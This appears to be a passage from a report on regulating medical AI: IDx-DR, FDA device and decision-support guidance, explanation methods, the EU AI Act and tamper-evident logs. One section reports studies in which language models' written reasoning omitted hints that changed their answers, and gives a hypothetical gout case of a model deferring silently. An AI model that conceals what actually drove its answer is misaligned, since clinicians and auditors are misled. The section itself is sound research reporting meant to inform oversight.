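- clinical data from realistic conditions, with confidence intervals, including how results vary between users and cameras;
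- a training programme for taking photographs, and a test of whether it works;
- a protocol that identifies technical changes large enough to affect safety or effectiveness;
- labelling with instructions, warnings and a summary of the clinical results.

The controls do not mention formal verification. They do not require an audit log either, although IDx-DR has a logging system that records each transaction.

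### Results in ordinary clinics

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the maker of IDx-DR has since renamed it LumineticsCore and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it. The clearest benefit of automated screening so far is that more patients get tested. In a randomised trial described in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026), an autonomous AI test raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. That figure doesn't show how many diagnoses were right.

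Evidence on accuracy in routine care is less encouraging. Van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) tested a European version of IDx-DR in a Dutch diabetes programme. Only 898 of 1,415 patients had photographs that passed the quality checks of both the experts and the software. Sensitivity was 91% under one definition of disease needing referral, but 68% under another. Aaron Lee and colleagues (2021) compared seven similar systems on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. These differences give clinics a strong reason to check a system's performance on their own patients and cameras.

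Companies still run trials like the one in 2018. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total.

### What the FDA recommends now

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance applies to AI devices generally and covers much of the same evidence as the IDx-DR review, in more detail.

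The company should describe the model, including its architecture, inputs, outputs and training method, well enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". This helps a reviewer look for likely weaknesses, but it is not enough for a proof. A proof applies to one particular set of weights, and an equivalent model with different weights could make mistakes on different patients.

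The FDA pays more attention to data management than it would for ordinary software because the model is "part of the mechanism of action". The company should explain how it collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and how uncertain the reference standard is. Developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different clinics than the training data. The FDA suggests that three or more clinics in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. In one of its examples of why this matters, every photograph of a melanoma contains a ruler, so the model may learn to recognise rulers instead. It will then score highly if the test photographs of melanomas contain rulers too.

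The FDA recommends that, when validating performance, the company fix the study plan in advance and not adjust the model after seeing the results. The company should report results separately by factors such as sex, age, race, clinic and equipment. If doctors will use the device's output to make decisions, the study may need to compare doctors working with and without the device. Where appropriate, the company should also check how the model responds to foreseeable changes in its inputs.

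Results for small groups can be very uncertain even in a large study. The draft includes a hypothetical device that screens for "Disease X" from heart recordings, tested on 25,000 patients. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders make up 0.3% of them, or 75 people. If a fifth of these 75 have the disease, as in the whole study, the group's reported sensitivity of 83.6% is based on about 15 patients and has a margin of error of roughly 19 percentage points either way.

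A model card is a short summary of what a model does, how the company tested it and where it may fail. The FDA offers a sample card but doesn't require one. Cards make devices easier to compare. They can also disclose limitations, and the sample includes a warning that only 10% of the patients were under 40. But the FDA says that telling users about a significant clinical risk "alone may not be an adequate risk control". It also warns that badly designed explanations can mislead users, and wants companies to test their explanations.

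Monitoring matters because patients, cameras and clinical practice change after approval. The FDA says that testing before sale may not fully control the resulting risks, but the agency does not generally require a monitoring plan for devices that use the 510(k) route, which is for products substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Monitoring can also be harder than the draft suggests. Under the plan for the Disease X device, performance is calculated automatically every six months. Patients with a positive result would normally get a heart scan to confirm or refute it, but most patients with a negative result would not, so routine records cannot show how many cases the device misses. IDx-DR has the same problem. If a clinic sent 300 patients whom IDx-DR had cleared to a specialist, about 13 would have retinopathy at the trial's rate, and finding 30 would probably mean that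 something had gone wrong.

None of these recommendations is final. The FDA put the guidance on one agenda's B-list, which is for documents it will finish if resources permit. MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, has said the centre plans to issue a final version.

The draft does not mention formal verification. A company could include a proof in its evidence on changes in inputs, but the draft does not indicate how much testing the proof would replace.

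### Changing the software after approval

A trial tests one version of a device. IDx-DR's original approval came with a protocol for deciding which software changes need a new submission. The company later made such a submission for version 2.3, in June 2022 according to Innolitics. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study, conducted at eight clinics in 2023, of a successor with a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina.

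A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve some changes to a device before the company makes them. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that the plan describes these changes and how the company will assess them. If a later change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective, the company does not need to make another submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. RAPS (2024) reported that the FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current version to 18 August 2025.

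Suppose a company wants its retina software to work with a second camera. Its plan might allow engineers to retrain the model on images from both cameras and release it if the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 80% on a sealed test set. The rule is sensible, but the new model could have the same sensitivity as the old one and miss disease in different patients. Reusing the test set for repeated updates would also make its results less reliable, which is the problem EASA warns about.

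Good records are very useful here because a company that has kept past photographs, and has permission to use them, can run both versions of the AI on all of them and ask experts to examine every disagreement. That could expose new mistakes that don't show up in the overall sensitivity, but it would not reveal patients whom both versions miss.

In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators from several countries, published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, which covers eight steps from planning a device to withdrawing it from use. It recommends keeping training data and model versions traceable, especially for models that adapt in use. It also warns about risks that a trial before approval may not detect, such as doctors losing skills because they rely on a device, or a device getting worse because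 another company changed the general-purpose model inside it.

Each country can decide what to adopt from the IMDRF draft, which is neither regulation nor guidance. One of the draft's steps combines verification with validation and clinical evaluation. Its references do not include ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

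### Gaps in the public record, and recalls

IDx-DR has an unusually detailed public record, with a published trial and a long FDA summary. Even so, the summary reports 33 patients without a usable IDx-DR result in one place and 38 in another.

Most AI devices have much less public documentation. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 points, such as whether they described the training data and the model's accuracy. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and just over half gave no performance measure. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined 691 devices and found that about 95% of the summaries did not report patient demographics.

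These studies covered only public documents, and the FDA may have seen far more evidence. But doctors and hospitals choosing a device usually haven't, and outsiders cannot audit unpublished evidence.

Recalls give some idea of how devices perform after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) followed 950 devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, or about 6%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

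Trials would probably have prevented some of these recalls, since they are a good way to find common errors in diagnosis, but they would be unlikely to catch a fault that affects one patient in 10,000. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because their products had more users to notice faults.

### The comparison with medicines

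The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy and reliability should matter more than explanation when doctors choose an AI tool. He compares such tools to medicines that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood, but good trials justified both treatments. Plausible theories have also led doctors to adopt treatments that later turned out to be useless or harmful.

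London is right that a patient is better off with an opaque test that works than with a well-explained one that doesn't. IDx-DR is only partly opaque, because it works by detecting damage that eye doctors already recognise. Abràmoff and colleagues expect this to make it more robust to small changes in an image. Still, software differs from a medicine in ways that weaken the comparison between the two.

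A software update can change a diagnostic tool in every clinic at once, whereas lithium tablets still contain the same substance that was tested in the original trials. A company can reduce much of the risk from updates by freezing the model, recording its version and testing each update, so this difference from drugs is mainly a reason to control changes carefully.

Differences between groups of patients are harder to deal with. Age, genes and other drugs can all change how a medicine works. A model may rely on any pattern in its training data, including ones unrelated to the disease, so its accuracy may also depend on the brand of the hospital's camera, which has no effect on a drug. A trial in five hospitals is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will work in a sixth than it would be for a drug.

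Clinical trials can miss rare failures in both drugs and diagnostic AI. The diabetes drug troglitazone went on sale in the United States in 1997, and its maker withdrew it in 2000 after it caused liver failure in a small number of patients. A trial of ordinary size could not have reliably detected such a rare effect, and regulators depend on doctors to report cases after approval. Doctors notice liver failure, but a patient whose retinopathy the AI missed gets an ordinary all-clear and may not find out it was wrong until their sight begins to fail.

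## Clinical decision software exempted because its reasoning can be reviewed

IDx-DR needed FDA review because it diagnoses patients from photographs, but some software that advises doctors does not. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted in December 2016, excluded this software from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition of the exclusion is that a clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A company whose product qualifies can sell it without first sending the FDA a clinical trial, test results or a software file. Of the rules for aircraft and medical devices described so far, this one comes closest to letting an explanation legally replace other evidence.

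### The four criteria

Software has to meet all four of the Act's criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring instrument such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients is still a device.
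4. It is meant to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion excludes IDx-DR and every other product that reads scans. The FDA's current guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), classifies a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, which the criterion excludes. The dosing device from the first section would also be excluded if a sensor supplied its readings continuously.

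For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its label identify the intended users and patients, the inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the results of any clinical studies that validated it. The output should also include anything unusual about the patient's data, such as a missing test result. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning.

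The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests. It does not ask them to measure how many of the software's errors clinicians catch, or to show that an explanation matches the software's computation. EASA does have an objective that explanations be valid, and it requires explanations in addition to learning assurance. An American company can decide for itself that its software meets the four criteria, and no reviewer checks that decision before the product goes on sale.

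### One list inside the exemption and one outside

The guidance includes worked examples. One product the FDA places inside the exemption suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease:

- Its inputs are the patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details, so it analyses no images or signals.
- All of these are medical information.
- It gives the doctor a list of options drawn from practice guidelines.
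- It names the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and indicates whether any expected information was missing.

A doctor can check the reasoning of software that follows written rules. If the software lists a drug because a blood result is above some limit, the doctor can look up both the limit and the result. The explanation can also be complete, because somebody wrote down the rules the software follows.

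The FDA's example of software outside the exemption is a program that suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. It reads the patient's record and the radiologist's written findings rather than the image. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor again gets a list of options. The FDA still considers the software a device because doctors cannot tell which parts of the record it uses, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

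All three faults are gaps in disclosure. By the FDA's reasoning, the company could apparently make the product exempt by filling them, without making the algorithm more accurate. The disclosures would have some value, since a doctor might reject a tool that nobody had tested on similar patients, but the FDA would no longer check the product's accuracy before sale.

### What the FDA relaxed in January 2026

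The FDA's first final guidance on the exemption, issued in 2022, was stricter. The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), reports that critics accused the agency of adding conditions with no clear basis in the Act. According to the National Law Review, the FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment. It issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January.

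| Subject | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for some long-term scores, such as the risk of future heart problems |
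| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| How the algorithm works | Summarise its logic or methods | Summarise the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |

The rules still apply to software that scores a patient's risk of a heart problem in the next 24 hours or sounds an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The change on single recommendations is reasonable when a patient has only one suitable treatment, since adding worse ones to make a list would not help. But it may be the software that determines that only one treatment is suitable, and if it is wrong, the doctor sees no alternative. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) warned that people are more likely to accept a single output than to choose critically from a list because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions.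 The 2026 guidance omits this warning and discusses automation bias only in connection with urgency and the level of automation.

Wrong suggestions can make radiologists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists got no explanations for the suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would have helped.

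### Clinicians shown a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested that directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

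Each clinician saw two cases without AI and then six with an AI model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see explanations, which were heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

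Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so their true effect could be a small harm, nothing or a moderate benefit. Even at the top of the interval, clinicians would have lost roughly four points by using the biased model.

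The heatmaps did reveal the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one that highlights bones, which carry information about age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still wrongly diagnosed that patient with pneumonia. An accurate, visible explanation can still fail if the reader doesn't work out what it implies.

The study is an imperfect test of the exemption. Clinicians may be less careful in a survey than with a real patient, and software that analyses X-rays does not meet the exemption's first criterion. Exempt software presents reasons mostly in words, which might be easier to check than coloured patches.

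### Written reasons and citations

More recent experiments have tested written reasons, and the results are not much better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of people who followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 37.7% of decisions with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made the advice somewhat more persuasive without helping people tell good advice from bad.

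Citations had a stronger effect on doctors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians who answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the model clearly helped overall. The researchers then separated the model's answers by whether a citation supported them:

| Situation | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
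|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong: physician adopts the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Model wrong, physician right: physician keeps their own answer | 92% | 35% |

If the citations caused these differences, they led to 43 more good decisions per 100 cases in the first row and 57 fewer per 100 in the second. They would improve decisions overall only if the model was right in more than 57% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right. The citations may not be the whole cause, because the questions answered with citations differed from those answered without them. Still, the result raises doubts about the FDA's recommendation to make sources available so that doctors can judge for themselves.

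Doctors also need to know enough to recognise bad reasoning. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave 228 physicians difficult cases, and without AI they chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time. A doctor who would have chosen wrongly alone is poorly placed to catch a mistake in the software's reasoning. The median decision across the whole experiment took 106 seconds, which leaves little time to read a study.

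*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of earlier research, describes an experiment in which explanations did help clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The benefit probably depends on the task and the form of the explanation, so companies have good reason to test their own explanations on clinicians, with some incorrect recommendations included. The FDA's guidance does not call for such tests.

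### Heatmaps that ignore the model

In Jabbour's study the heatmaps were informative but clinicians misread them. Other heatmaps contain little information about the model in the first place.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmap methods by replacing a trained image network's weights with random ones. This erased what the network had learned, so a heatmap that explained the trained network should have changed completely. With some methods it did, but with others, including guided backpropagation, it looked much the same even after the researchers had randomized the later layers, where the network forms its answer. These heatmaps mostly traced the edges of objects. A doctor who saw a neat outline of the lungs might well conclude that the model had used the right part of the image.

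In 2021, Nishanth Arun and colleagues ran similar checks on eight heatmap methods for chest X-rays. They tested whether each method's heatmaps located the abnormality, changed when the researchers scrambled the network's weights, and stayed consistent when they retrained the network. Every method failed at least one test.

Even heatmaps that depend on the weights can mislead. Many of them measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. In the faulty dosing network from the first section, the dose stays at 8 for readings from 14 to 19.9. At a reading of 16, such a method would therefore assign zero importance to the reading, although it is the network's only input and completely determines the dose. At 19.95, where the dose rises steeply, the same method would give an importance of 50 and could alert an engineer to the fault. Users need to know that these methods measure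 only the effect of small input changes, which doesn't fully explain why the network gave a particular output.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Language models can produce fluent explanations of their answers, and many now write out their reasoning before answering. They generate these explanations the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanations describe what determined the answer, even though they appear to be exactly what the fourth criterion requires.

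To test this, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions in 2025 with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are poor evidence that an explanation is honest.

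In the same year, Katie Matton and colleagues changed individual facts in medical exam questions to see which ones affected a model's answer, then compared these with the facts the model cited in its explanation. Some explanations were misleading about which facts had affected the answer.

Omission is much rarer in some other tests. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) planted no hints and instead asked pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. They looked for models that answered "yes" to both and justified each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but well under 1% for the best reasoning models of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggle to conceal what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps, which makes sense because the text is then part of the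 computation. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these experiments and can do more without writing anything down, and their rates may be higher or lower.

These results mean that an audit log can accurately record what a model wrote without showing what caused its answer. Suppose a referral letter mentions that a senior colleague suspects gout. The software suggests gout, and its reasoning lists the swollen toe and a blood result but not the colleague's opinion. A complete log would contain the letter, the reasoning and the suggestion, word for word. But if the model had simply deferred to the colleague, the reasoning would be a false account of how it reached its answer.

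Like recordings from an aircraft, the log can still help an auditor check whether the stated reasons were complete. The auditor can rerun the case on the same version of the model without the sentence about the colleague, repeating the run if the output varies. If the suggestion changes, the stated reasons were incomplete. This test requires access to the model as well as the log, and someone must first suspect that the sentence influenced the suggestion.

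The FDA has not yet made clear how it will treat language models under the exemption. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. The FDA took comments until 19 October and has described the paper as neither policy nor draft guidance, so a rule could be years away.

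### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining opaque models and build models that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. The rules or points accurately explain the model's output because the model uses them to compute it.

The best-known medical example is a model of pneumonia risk that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It is a generalised additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up:

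risk score = g₁(age) + g₂(asthma) + g₃(blood pressure) + …

Each g is a curve or a short table that a doctor can inspect. The model also included some pairs of inputs, which people can view as coloured grids.

When the researchers inspected the model, they found that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care. The model would have scored better on a test on past patients because of this mistake, since the prediction was correct for them. Doctors could see the problem in the model and remove or correct the asthma term.

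The readable model ranked patients by risk slightly better than a random forest, a standard opaque method, did on the same data. Rudin argues that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age and test results. Exempt software uses these kinds of inputs, because the first criterion excludes images and signals. Readable models are therefore most practical for the products that skip FDA review, and the FDA could reasonably expect companies to use one or explain why they can't.

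The dosing network is simple enough to review this way. An engineer who plotted its dose against the reading would immediately see the spike at the right-hand edge.

People can see how a model works and still miss its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see a simple model's inner workings were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted participants. The participants were members of the public, and doctors might do better with a medical model.

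Explanations of opaque models have also exposed faults. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues at the University of Washington examined neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heatmaps and other methods showed that the networks relied partly on text markers and other features outside the lungs, which varied with the hospital that supplied the image. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals.

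Caruana's and DeGrave's teams could compare many cases, suspect a pattern, and test it on new data, which a doctor assessing one patient cannot do. Explanations therefore seem more reliable when developers use them before release than when each clinician has a couple of minutes to use them as a safeguard.

### Explanations that come with a proof

Some researchers use formal verification to produce explanations that are guaranteed to match the model. Alexey Ignatiev, Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues developed one of the main kinds, called an abductive explanation. It is a set of facts about a case that determines the model's answer whatever the other inputs are, and that would no longer do so if any fact were removed.

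Suppose an invented tool recommends referring a patient who scores at least 5 points:

| Sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Chest pain | 3 |
| Abnormal blood test | 2 |
| Age over 65 | 2 |
| Smoker | 1 |

A patient with the first three signs, who doesn't smoke, scores 7. To find an explanation, an algorithm starts with all four facts and tries to release them one at a time:

- **Smoking:** if it can take either value, the score is 7 or 8. The recommendation cannot change, so smoking is not needed.
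- **Age:** if age can vary too, the score is at least 5. Age is not needed either.
- **Blood test:** if this can also vary, the score could fall to 3. The fact has to stay.
- **Chest pain:** without it, the score could fall to 2. It has to stay.

The explanation is that chest pain and an abnormal blood test guarantee a referral, regardless of age and smoking. For a neural network, each step in finding such an explanation requires a verifier like those used on ACAS Xu to check whether the answer can change when some inputs are fixed and the rest are free to vary.

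An ordinary method might suggest the same rule after trying random values for the free inputs. If the referral stayed the same in 1,000 random trials, it could still change for up to 0.3% of such values, by the rule of three. The proof rules out any exception within the stated ranges, but it is much harder to obtain. Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett (2023) produced guaranteed explanations for image networks, including one that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, but the networks were small and the guarantee covered only limited changes to the other pixels.

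A guaranteed explanation can also mislead. If the algorithm had released the blood test before age, it would have found that chest pain and age over 65 guarantee a referral. Both explanations are correct, but a doctor who saw only the original explanation might think that age played no part. For large models, an explanation may need so many facts that nobody could use it.

The guarantee covers only the model's computation, so the prediction can still be wrong about the patient. For a pneumonia model like Caruana's, a verifier might prove that asthma and normal blood pressure are enough for the model to predict low risk. That explanation would describe the computation correctly, but a doctor would still have to know that patients with both asthma and pneumonia can be in serious danger.

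## The EU AI Act: mandatory logs and technical files

In the United States, a company can sell exempt decision software without showing a regulator any file about it. The European Union's AI Act, which covers many industries, requires records for every system it classes as high-risk. It also requires evidence that these systems perform well enough, but largely lets the company choose what evidence to provide.

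### What a company has to supply

Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the "provider", and the hospital or other organisation that uses it is the "deployer". The provider has most of the duties concerning evidence.

| Article | What the provider has to do | What this produces |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | Evidence of performance |
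| 11 | Write the technical file before sale and keep it up to date | A record of design, training and tests |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging for the system's whole lifetime | A record of use |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, limits and known risks | A record that includes measured performance |
| 14 | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | A means of human control |
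| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Evidence of performance |

Annex IV of the Act specifies what the technical file must contain. For example, the provider must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, state how accurate the system is for particular groups of people, and explain why its performance measures are suitable.

The technical file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including the one on accuracy, so a complete and honest file about an inaccurate system would not be enough. But the Act sets no figure for accuracy. Article 9 calls for "probabilistic thresholds" and lets the provider choose them. Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that neither Article 9 nor Article 15 specifies what form the evidence must take.

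The maker of the faulty dosing network from the first section could promise that 99.9% of doses will stay within the limit, test the network on 10,000 past readings, and pass. The maker could also include a proof in the technical file, but the Act does not mention formal verification or specify which tests a proof could replace.

The Act is also general about logs. According to Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The maker of a medical device must work out which events are relevant, and Article 12 does not require the log to contain the images the device analysed. A draft European standard, *prEN 18229-1*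 (2026), will probably provide more detail, with separate clauses on the events to record for each purpose.

Providers must keep the technical file for ten years after they put the system on the market. Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires them to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months would be too short for a retina test that patients take once a year, because the log of a missed case could be gone before the next test finds the disease. A sensible provider would keep these logs for several years, and an assessor could insist on this because the period must suit the system's purpose.

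### Medical devices and aviation

An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under one of the laws in Annex I. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of the annex, which includes medical devices. Aviation is in Section B, where the requirements have to be introduced through other laws.

Article 108 does this for aviation by amending the EU's main aviation law. When the European Commission writes rules for AI safety components in aviation, it must take into account the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. EASA's proposal of November 2025 is a step towards such rules. Because the Commission only has to take the requirements into account, it can adapt them, for instance by relying on crash-survivable recorders. The Act's retention periods come after Article 15, so aviation rules can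 set their own.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It added the same instruction to seven more articles of the aviation law and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It left medical devices in Section A, although in December 2025 the Commission had proposed moving them to Section B as part of a separate reform of device law.

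### New dates and missing standards

The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The changes to aviation law have applied since 27 July 2026.

Devices already on the market in August 2028 will not have to comply until their makers significantly change the design. One unit sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same model. The exemption spares companies from reassessing devices that have worked well for years. It also gives them a reason to put off improvements, since they may have to meet the whole Act if they replace an old network with a better one.

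The Commission may narrow some of the Act's duties before they apply to medical devices. By August 2027, it has to specify where a provider can skip a requirement because product law already gives equal protection. Device law already requires a detailed technical file, so the Commission could probably limit some of Article 11. Article 12 looks harder to limit because device law has no general duty to keep automatic logs.

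The European Union postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A system that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still working on the rest. That standard covers how a company organises its work, and there is still no harmonised standard for showing that a system is accurate or robust.

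### A retina test in 2028

Suppose a company wants to start selling a new retina-screening system in Europe in autumn 2028. The software gives doctors information for a diagnosis, so the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts it in class IIa or higher. An independent body, which EU law calls a notified body, must assess devices in these classes, and this requirement makes the system high-risk under the AI Act too.

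The company goes through one assessment and prepares one technical file for both laws. The device regulation requires a clinical evaluation, a risk analysis, and verification and validation of the software. The AI Act also requires information on the training data, human oversight, logging, and accuracy for different groups of patients.

Staff at the notified body, which the company pays, read the file and audit the company's quality system. Unlike the FDA, which reviewed IDx-DR before sale, government regulators in the EU do not normally review such a device before it is sold, but national authorities can demand the file later. Bodies that already assess medical devices can also check the AI requirements if the authorities have confirmed that they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

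Most of the tests are the company's own. For a retina test, the main one would be a clinical study that compares the software's answers with those of experts. Annex VII of the Act gives the notified body several ways to go further:

- It can have full access to the training, validation and test data where its work requires this.
- It can ask for more evidence or more tests.
- If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
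- If every other reasonable means has failed, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters.

Formal verification requires the model's parameters. The Act allows access to them only as a last resort, so assessors will probably use it very rarely.

Once clinics use the device, the company can check the logs for signs of problems. In the IDx-DR trial, 29% of patients with a result tested positive. If a clinic's logs showed that share falling to 15% in the month after it bought a new camera, the company would have reason to investigate. The camera might be causing the device to miss disease, or the clinic might be testing healthier patients. To find out which, experts would have to examine some of the photographs, so the company needs to have stored them.

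If a patient lost their sight after an all-clear, investigators could use the log to find out which software version ran and what it reported. The device regulation gives the manufacturer at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. But someone first has to connect the patient's blindness with a test that may have been done years earlier.

### Making a log hard to falsify

A company that faces a lawsuit may be tempted to change its log. Cryptography can make such a change detectable. The usual method relies on a hash function H, which turns any text into a short code. Changing a single character gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. Each log entry's code also depends on the code before it:

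code of entry n = H(entry n, code of entry n − 1)

If someone changes a logged dose from 13 to 8, the code of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any later code. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the device has to send its latest code regularly to an outsider, such as a regulator. The outsider learns nothing about the patients from the code but can use it to check the log later. The time-stamping company Surety began printing its codes in *The New York Times* in 1995, which made them very hard to change afterward.

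A related design arranges the codes in a tree. An auditor can then confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million by checking about 20 codes, without seeing any other patient's record.

This protection starts only when the device writes the entry, so it cannot reveal an event the device never logged or a false reading from a broken sensor. If the dosing device gives a patient 13 units when the limit is 10, even a perfectly protected log proves only that nobody has altered the recorded dose.

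Newer cryptographic methods can also prove that a particular model produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the model's parameters. An auditor could use this to catch a company that got approval for one model and ran a cheaper one. *SoK* treats cryptographic records of origin as a boundary case of formal methods, because a second tool can check them independently. That check confirms where an output came from but does not show whether a diagnosis was right.

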